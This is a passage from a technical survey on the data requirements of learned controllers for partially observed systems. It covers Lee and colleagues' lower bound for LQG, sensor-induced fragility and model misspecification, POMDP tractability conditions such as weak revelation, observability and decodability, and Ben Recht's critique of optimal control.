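In their setting, an engineer makes N separate recordings of a plant, each of the same length, while a fixed exploration policy supplies the commands. The plant's matrices depend on an unknown parameter θ. An algorithm turns the recordings into a fixed linear controller, which then runs on the plant. For large enough N, its average excess cost on the worst plant close to the true one is at least

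Tr(H FI⁻¹) / (4N)

The bound has to consider nearby plants because an algorithm that ignores the data could be right about one particular plant by luck.

The Hessian H measures how much a wrong parameter raises the cost. When the controller that is optimal for a guess θ̂ runs on the true plant, the cost is lowest if the guess is right. H is the second derivative of that cost with respect to θ̂ at that point, so an error of e in a single parameter adds about He²/2.

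FI, the Fisher information in one recording, measures how sharply the data distinguish the true parameter from nearby values. With N recordings, the most accurate estimates have a variance of about 1/(N × FI). If the exploration policy keeps the plant stable and excites it steadily, FI grows in proportion to the length of a recording, so the bound depends on the total amount of data.

With several parameters, the trace is the sum of H/FI over suitably chosen directions in parameter space. A parameter that is hard to estimate does no harm if the controller doesn't depend on it. Lee and colleagues conclude that engineers should design experiments around the control task, so that the data are most informative about the parameters that matter most for the cost.

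Certainty equivalence comes within a factor of two of the bound. Its average excess cost is H/2 times the variance of the estimate, or H/(2N × FI), while the bound is H/(4N × FI). For the one-variable plant above, with θ as the motor's strength, H is about 104. If the data determine the strength with a standard error of 5 per cent, the average excess cost of certainty equivalence is about 0.13, and a bound of this form is 0.065. With plenty of data, no method in this class can do much better than fitting a model and treating it as exact. With little data, the bound does not apply, and a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better.

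The bound still applies when the policy receives a stack of past observations. The optimal LQG controller already uses the entire history through its Kalman filter, and the excess cost comes from not knowing θ. A longer window helps the controller estimate the state, but it adds nothing to the recordings the algorithm learned from. The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear policies or policies that keep adapting while they run, so it doesn't apply to every recurrent network.

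### When a better sensor makes learning harder

Lee and colleagues then calculated the bound for a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant:

A = [2 1; 0 2],  B = [0; θ],  C = [1 0]

The true θ is 1. The number σ sets both the penalty on effort and the variance of the sensor noise. As σ shrinks, the optimal cost and the Fisher information under a fixed stabilizing exploration policy both approach constants. But H grows as 2048σ^(−3/2), so if σ falls by a factor of 100, the learner needs 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost.

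The exponent comes from two slowly decaying motions, one in the regulator and one in the filter. When σ is small, each leaves a part of any deviation that is multiplied by only λ = 1 − √σ per step. Errors in the two don't reinforce each other if the model is right, but if the motor's strength is off by a fraction e, the regulator's slow motion keeps driving the filter's. A sensor reading that differs from its prediction by 1 then changes the motor command t steps later by about 64etλᵗ. Squaring this and summing over all t gives an excess cost of 1024σ^(−3/2)e², and H is twice the coefficient of e².

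With the full state measured, only the regulator's slow motion remains and the factor t disappears. The difference is very large even at σ = 0.01, where the last column gives the standard error in θ at which certainty equivalence has an average excess cost of 0.01:

| Plant | H for small σ | H at σ = 0.01 | Standard error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, one variable measured | 2048σ^(−3/2) | 2,048,000 | 0.01% |
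| Stable, one combination measured | 2.53σ^(−3/2) | 2,530 | 0.3% |
| Unstable, both variables measured | 9σ^(−1/2) | 90 | 1.5% |

The plant in the first row is also fragile in Doyle's sense. For small σ, the LQG loop becomes unstable if the motor is too strong by a fraction of about σ/8. When the controller measures both variables, that fraction is about 2√σ. At σ = 0.01, the two fractions are roughly 0.1 and 20 per cent.

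Much of this difficulty comes from the objective, and adding fictitious noise can restore robustness here too. The controller then no longer approaches the LQG optimum as data accumulate, but most engineers would accept that to get a loop that doesn't fail when the motor is 0.1 per cent stronger than modelled.

### Difficulties in the plant and sensor

Changing the objective helps less when the plant has an unstable zero close to an unstable pole. Lee and colleagues studied a plant with two poles at 1, the edge of stability in discrete time, and a zero at 1 + ξ. As ξ shrinks, the measurements contain less information about one of the plant's motions, and H grows at least as fast as ξ⁻⁷. The plant also moves more, which makes the recordings more informative, but only by a factor of about ξ⁻³. The bound therefore scales as ξ⁻⁴/N, so halving ξ means 16 times as much data is needed for the same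 excess cost.

The optimal cost also grows, at most as fast as ξ⁻³, but the cost of learning relative to it still grows as 1/ξ. This supports Xu and colleagues' observation with the partly hidden pole that the plants hardest to control were also the hardest to learn to control.

A sensor can also make a plant both sensitive to errors and hard to identify. In another example, the sensor reads x₁ + sx₂, and the optimal cost approaches 28 as s grows. H increases as 86s while the information from each time step falls as 18.6/s², so the amount of data required grows as s³. Random pushes with a standard deviation of 100 raise the information almost a thousandfold, to 17,600/s², but it still falls as s grows.

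The designer may be able to choose s, and a larger value isn't always worse. In a version of this plant with different disturbances, raising s from 0 to 3 lowered both the optimal cost and the sensitivity to errors but slowed identification. The best sensor therefore depends on how much data the designer expects to have, and larger values of s are better when data are plentiful. Lee and colleagues point out that this calculation requires the true parameter, which the designer doesn't know, and suggest using the worst plausible value instead.

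### Errors that more data won't remove

The bound falls as 1/N only if the recordings contain information about every parameter that matters. Recordings of a controller that already works well may lack this information. Suppose the plant is next x = ax + bu + w and the recorded policy is always u = −1.5x. The data then determine only a − 1.5b. A plant with a = 2 and b = 1 produces the same recordings as one with a = 5 and b = 3, however long they run, but the two have different optimal controllers. Adding random perturbations to the commands solves this problem, as in dual control.

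Misspecification is worse because no experiment can fix it while the model keeps the wrong form. In Lee and colleagues' example, the motor acts on the two state variables through B = [θ; 1], but the engineer assumes B = [θ; 1 + ε] and fits only θ. The estimate of θ converges to the right value, but the controller still uses the wrong second entry, and for small ε its excess cost is proportional to ε²H regardless of the amount of data. On the plant related to Doyle's, H grows without limit as σ shrinks, so even a tiny mistake in the assumed part of the model can cause a large excess cost.

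In this example the engineer could fit the second entry as well, but real plants have nonlinearities, delays and vibrations that no choice of A, B and C can reproduce. Similarly, the H∞ controllers in the camera experiments reached their best performance after a few hundred data points because the remaining error by then came mostly from the form of the model. After that, the engineer needs either a richer model or a controller that tolerates the error.

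## Which partially observed problems can be solved efficiently, 2020 to 2026

If a linear model has the right form, a learned controller gets steadily closer to the best one as data accumulate. In a general POMDP, learning a near-optimal policy can take an impossible amount of data, and planning is PSPACE-complete even for an agent that knows the model. Both POMDP results are worst-case, and since about 2020 researchers have looked for conditions that exclude the worst cases. Most of these conditions require the observations to carry some information about the hidden state.

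### A lock that gives no feedback

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, illustrate the worst case for learning with a combination lock. The state starts good and stays good only while the agent takes the correct action for each step. After a single mistake, it is bad for the rest of the episode. The observations look the same in both states until the end, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if the state is still good. With 10 actions at each of 10 steps, there are 10 billion possible sequences, and each failure rules out only one, so no algorithm can avoid trying a large share of them.

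The lock requires a lot of data but hardly any computation, because anyone who knows the model can read off the right sequence. In the PSPACE result, the agent has the complete model and needs no data, but working out what to do is computationally hard. A condition that removes one of these obstacles may leave the other in place.

If the agent can also see a lamp that is green 85 per cent of the time in the good state and 15 per cent of the time in the bad one, it can learn the right actions one step at a time. It tries each of the 10 actions at the first step, keeps the one that usually turns the lamp green, and moves on to the second step. Testing 10 actions at each of the 10 steps takes 100 tests. With 20 tries per test, a majority of green results reliably identifies the right action, so the agent needs about 2,000 tries instead of 10 billion.

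### Weakly revealing observations

Let E be the matrix whose columns give the probability of each observation in each state. If b is a distribution over states, Eb is the resulting distribution over observations. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of E is at least some α > 0 at every step, which means that

‖Ex‖₂ ≥ α‖x‖₂ for every vector x

For the lamp, α is 0.7. For the original lock it is zero.

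The weakly revealing condition requires different mixtures of states, as well as different individual states, to produce different distributions of observations. Suppose one state always shows red, another always shows green, and a third shows either colour with equal probability. Any two of these states are easy to tell apart, but an even mixture of the first two produces red and green with the same probabilities as the third, so the condition excludes this case.

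The condition requires at least as many possible observations as states. Chi Jin and colleagues used it for such problems in 2020, and Liu and colleagues extended it to allow the next m observations to reveal the state together. For instance, two images of a cart and pole together show their speeds.

Their algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, repeats three steps:

1. It keeps every weakly revealing model that explains the data almost as well as the best-fitting one.
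2. Among these, it finds the model and policy that together promise the highest reward.
3. It runs that policy for one episode and adds the result to the data.

With high probability the true model is in the set, so the predicted reward is at least as high as any policy can actually earn. If the chosen policy earns the predicted reward, it is therefore close to optimal. If it earns less, the model must be wrong about something the policy encounters, and the new data are evidence against that model. In the original lock, a failure is evidence against only one sequence, but in a weakly revealing problem the observations also show where the model is wrong.

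Liu and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/α and in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. The number of episodes grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes. Some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. In the m-step version, the bound contains a power of Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and some problems need about Aᵐ⁻¹ episodes.

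This algorithm is efficient in its use of data but not in computation. A direct search over models and policies takes time exponential in HS²A + HSO, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and O the number of observations. For 10 steps, 5 states, 3 actions and 5 observations, that sum is 1,000.

### Why a filter forgets

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, worked on the computing problem for an agent that knows the model. They assume that distinct beliefs give distinguishable observations:

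‖Eb − Eb'‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b'‖₁ for all beliefs b and b'

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, and γ no longer stands for the discount factor. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = ½. This ℓ1-observability is equivalent to the weakly revealing condition up to factors that depend on the numbers of states and observations. It is stricter than observability in control theory because each single observation has to be informative. The condition doesn't restrict the dynamics, which a designer often can't change, whereas adding better sensors may be possible.

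Under this condition, a filter forgets a wrong starting belief. Suppose that b is the correct belief and b' the belief of a second filter with the wrong prior. Measure the gap between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. Applying the dynamics to both beliefs can't widen the gap. After an observation, its average size is

KL(b, b') − KL(Eb, Eb')

The gap between the filters' beliefs therefore shrinks by the gap between their predictions of the observation. Observability ensures that filters with different beliefs about the state also make different predictions of the observation, so on average each observation brings their beliefs closer.

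In the tiger problem, listening gives the correct door 85 per cent of the time. If one agent correctly believes that the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.5, and a second agent puts that probability at 0.9, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their beliefs is 0.51 nats. The first agent expects to hear the tiger on the left with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.78, a divergence of 0.19 nats between their predictions. After one report, the divergence between their beliefs falls to 0.32 nats on average.

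This argument alone proves only slow forgetting. To reduce the error to ε, it needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and planning requires such a small error at each step that the window could be longer than the whole task. With a finer analysis of how the gap fluctuates, Golowich and colleagues showed that the average difference between the beliefs after t steps is at most

(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ S

when the second filter starts from a uniform belief. Anything that happened long ago therefore hardly matters, and a policy can rely on a window of recent actions and observations. The planner treats each possible window as a state and solves the resulting MDP by dynamic programming. The window's length grows only with the logarithm of the problem size, so the computing time is

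H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows, but only logarithmically. For a problem of size n = 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial such as n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

A polynomial-time planner for all observable POMDPs would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Under the same conjecture, Golowich and colleagues show that requiring only that any two states look different, as in the red and green example, isn't enough to guarantee planning in quasi-polynomial time.

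### Learning and planning together

An agent that doesn't know the model also has to explore hidden states without seeing which ones it has reached. The algorithm in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) does this without searching for the most optimistic model. It looks for a small set of policies whose observation distributions can be combined, in weighted sums with bounded weights, to reproduce those of any other policy. Different distributions over states give different distributions over observations, so policies that cover all the observation distributions also reach the hidden states. The agent uses data from these policies to estimate the transitions between windows.

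The two kinds of cost now compare as follows:

| Problem | Data needed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock, unknown sequence | exponential | exponential, to try the sequences |
| Weakly revealing, unknown model | polynomial | exponential |
| Observable, known model | none | quasi-polynomial |
| Observable, unknown model | quasi-polynomial | quasi-polynomial |

The third and fourth rows assume that γ is constant. The last algorithm may need more data than optimistic maximum likelihood, but its worst-case computing time is far shorter.

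### Forgetting through random dynamics

Kara and Yüksel proved that finite-window policies can be near-optimal, using the fact that random dynamics make the filter forget its initial belief. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) lists this effect, called mixing, and observability as the two ways to ensure exponential forgetting. The mixing condition uses the same two Dobrushin coefficients, which measure overlap, as Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on filter errors. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) explains that the filter forgets if states lead to several others with appreciable probability, or if several states can produce the same observation.

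The mixing must occur under every action, which is a strong requirement for a controlled system. Golowich and colleagues point out that the overlap condition becomes harder to meet as observations become more informative, whereas observability becomes easier to meet. A perfect sensor makes the problem fully observed and easy, yet it gives no overlap. Both conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

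Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, showed how to learn finite-window policies from one long recording. The agent acts at random, counts how often each window follows another, and computes the best policy for the estimated window model. The real system depends on its whole history, so the counts don't come from the window model the agent is trying to estimate, but forgetting keeps the system close to that model.

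The proof assumes that every transition has a probability of at least p and every observation a probability of at least q in every state. The difference between any two beliefs is then multiplied by at most 1 − Spq at each step. For a fixed window, the data needed grow as 1/ε², as in a fully observed problem, whereas earlier analyses gave 1/ε⁴. Ignoring everything before the window adds a separate error, which more data can't reduce.

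The guarantee is much weaker than the algorithm's performance in the paper's test problem. A hidden state takes one of two values and switches 5 per cent of the time. The agent can either bet on the value or probe the state, which earns nothing but usually reveals the value. With p at 0.05 and q at 0.025, the factor is 0.9975, so each extra step in the window lowers the proven bound on the window error by only 0.25 per cent. If the window must also grow to meet a target error, the bound on the data needed grows as one over that error, raised to a power of about 3,800. In simulation, the algorithm still approached the best value in the window model for every window length from one to five steps, and longer windows had higher values.

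### Planning without forgetting

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, replaced observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. In the red and green example, the rule can guess the first or third state with equal probability after red, and the second or third after green. It is right half the time in every state, so the example is ½-decodable, even though it isn't observable and has more states than observations.

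The planner runs the guessing rule at every step. Dobson and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a process in which a hidden coin toss, with probability ρ/2, makes the guess certain to be right. The agent doesn't know when this happens. But over a window of

L = (2/ρ) log(4H²/ε)

steps, it almost certainly happens at least once. If the agent knew when the most recent such revelation occurred, it could ignore everything earlier and compute its belief from the guess and the later observations. Since it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for each of the L possible times, rounded to a grid. These probabilities can depend on events long before the window, so the filter doesn't have to forget. The computing time is again quasi-polynomial for any fixed ρ.

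Every observable POMDP with constant γ is decodable, with ρ at least γ²/9. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best ρ and the guessing rule in polynomial time, while computing the best γ is NP-hard. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related version of observability, and Dobson and colleagues saw that the strategy applied to decodable POMDPs and simplified it.

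Decodability helps with planning but not necessarily with learning. The combination lock has two states, so a random guess of the state is right half the time and the lock is ½-decodable. Planning is easy when the lock is known, but an agent that doesn't know the sequence still has to try almost every possible one.

### Seeing part of the hidden state

Simulators often give the learner the full state during training. If the last L actions and observations always determine the state, a learner that never sees the state may need on the order of Aᴸ samples, where A is the number of actions. A learner that sees the state during training needs only polynomial amounts of data and computation. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that outside such problems, copying a full-state teacher can fail, as it does in the tiger problem.

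Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information*, studied a learner that can see only some of the state variables and chooses which ones at each step. A radio, for example, may have time to test only a few channels before transmitting. They proved that learning still takes on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² episodes in the worst case, even if only one variable remains hidden.

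An agent may be unable to work out the state by looking at different variables in turn. Suppose the lock shows two random bits at each step, which are equal in the good state and different in the bad one. Either bit alone is a fair coin toss. If the agent can look at only one bit per step and the lock draws new bits every time, it learns nothing about the state.

Shi and colleagues identified two kinds of problem in which letting the agent observe some variables of its choice does help. In the first, the agent also gets noisy information about the other variables that is good enough to distinguish their possible values. In the second, the variables change independently of one another and there are limits on how the agent adapts its choice of what to observe. In both, the total reward lost while learning grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. If the variables are radio channels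 that are each either busy or idle, testing one more channel per step reduces the bound on lost reward for the first kind of problem by at least a factor of four.

### Recht's case against optimal control

Most of these results treat good decision-making as the solution of an optimization problem. In a March 2026 blog post, *At least it's an ethos?*, Ben Recht disputes this as a basis for engineering, although his earlier work with Mania and Tu supported certainty equivalence for linear systems. Recht writes that optimal control, in its most ambitious form, is meant to be a universal recipe for decisions under uncertainty, in which one chooses the right cost function and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. But exact solutions are out of reach over more than a few steps, and measurement uncertainty makes the problem PSPACE-complete or undecidable. Engineers then have to approximate, and can't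 be sure they are still solving the original problem.

LQR is tractable, but Doyle's counterexample showed that it can lose its robustness once the controller has to estimate the state. Recht concludes that optimal control is useful for organizing a design, since adjusting two cost matrices is easier than tuning dozens of gains, but that it gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". In his view, robustness comes mainly from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programs.

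PSPACE-completeness is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that every POMDP is intractable. Golowich and colleagues note that the simpler hardness proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis relies on problems where the agent observes nothing. Robots, by contrast, usually have informative sensors. Some approximate solvers, such as SARSOP, also report upper and lower bounds on the optimal value for the given model, which give the engineer some measure of the approximation error.

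But the new theorems don't make planning practical by themselves. One example is a 100-step task with 10 states, 2 actions and the sensor that reports the true state half the time, where the acceptable loss is 1 out of a possible reward of about 100. Even if C were 1, the observability theorem would require a window of about 110 steps, which is longer than the task. The decodability theorem requires a window of only 39 steps, but there are more than 10⁵⁰ possible records of that length. The theorems help explain why short windows can work, but an engineer would still choose the window by experiment.

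### Do real tasks meet the conditions?

The cart and pole with a camera fails the one-step observability condition because two states with the same position and angle but different velocities produce the same image, so γ is zero. Decodability is only slightly better. If a designer divides each of the two velocities into 10 levels, the best guess from a single image is right only 1 per cent of the time in the worst case, and the planner's formula gives a window of more than 2,000 steps for a 100-step task. The m-step weakly revealing condition suits the cart better because later images reveal the velocities, but it does not come with an efficient planner. All these bounds also grow with the number of states, which is infinite in a continuous system.

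Song and colleagues tested the stronger assumption that recent observations determine the state exactly. They trained networks to predict the full state of three simulated walking robots from images. Prediction errors persisted, especially in the first few steps of an episode. This suggests that the assumption is too strict for these tasks, although some of the error may have come from the networks or their training.

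People can use a window or a recurrent network without checking a theorem's conditions, and many tasks that violate those conditions may still be easy. The conditions are more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. If a task resembles the lock, with a long series of choices and no sign of a mistake until the end, more training is unlikely to help much, but a sensor that detects mistakes early could help a great deal.

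### What the theorems say about a wrong model

The planning theorems assume that the model is exact. Observability removes the effect of a wrong starting belief, but it doesn't correct a wrong sensor model. In the tiger example, the agent treats a 70 per cent accurate sensor as 85 per cent accurate. While it listens, γ is 0.4 for the real sensor and 0.7 for the modelled one, so the effect of the prior would fade quickly with either model. The agent still becomes too confident and opens a door too soon.

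Learning from the real system avoids this mistake. An algorithm that counts what follows each window, such as Jordan and Kamgarpour's, would learn how often two matching reports are right. But its guarantee holds only if the system keeps behaving as it did during the recording. Optimistic maximum likelihood also requires the true system to belong to the family of models it searches. If the system has more hidden states than the designer allowed for, it falls outside that family, and the estimated reward may no longer be an upper limit on what a policy can earn.

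These results do not resolve Recht's concern about fragility. They show that some POMDPs are easier to solve than the worst case, but a policy that is optimal for its model and efficient to compute can still fail on a slightly different plant. LQG is the clearest example, since it is among the easiest partially observed problems to solve. Robust control offers rigorous guarantees against model error, so robustness does not come from experience alone, but these guarantees cover only the errors that the designer included. Simulation and pilot programs can find some of the others if the tests include the conditions in which those errors matter.
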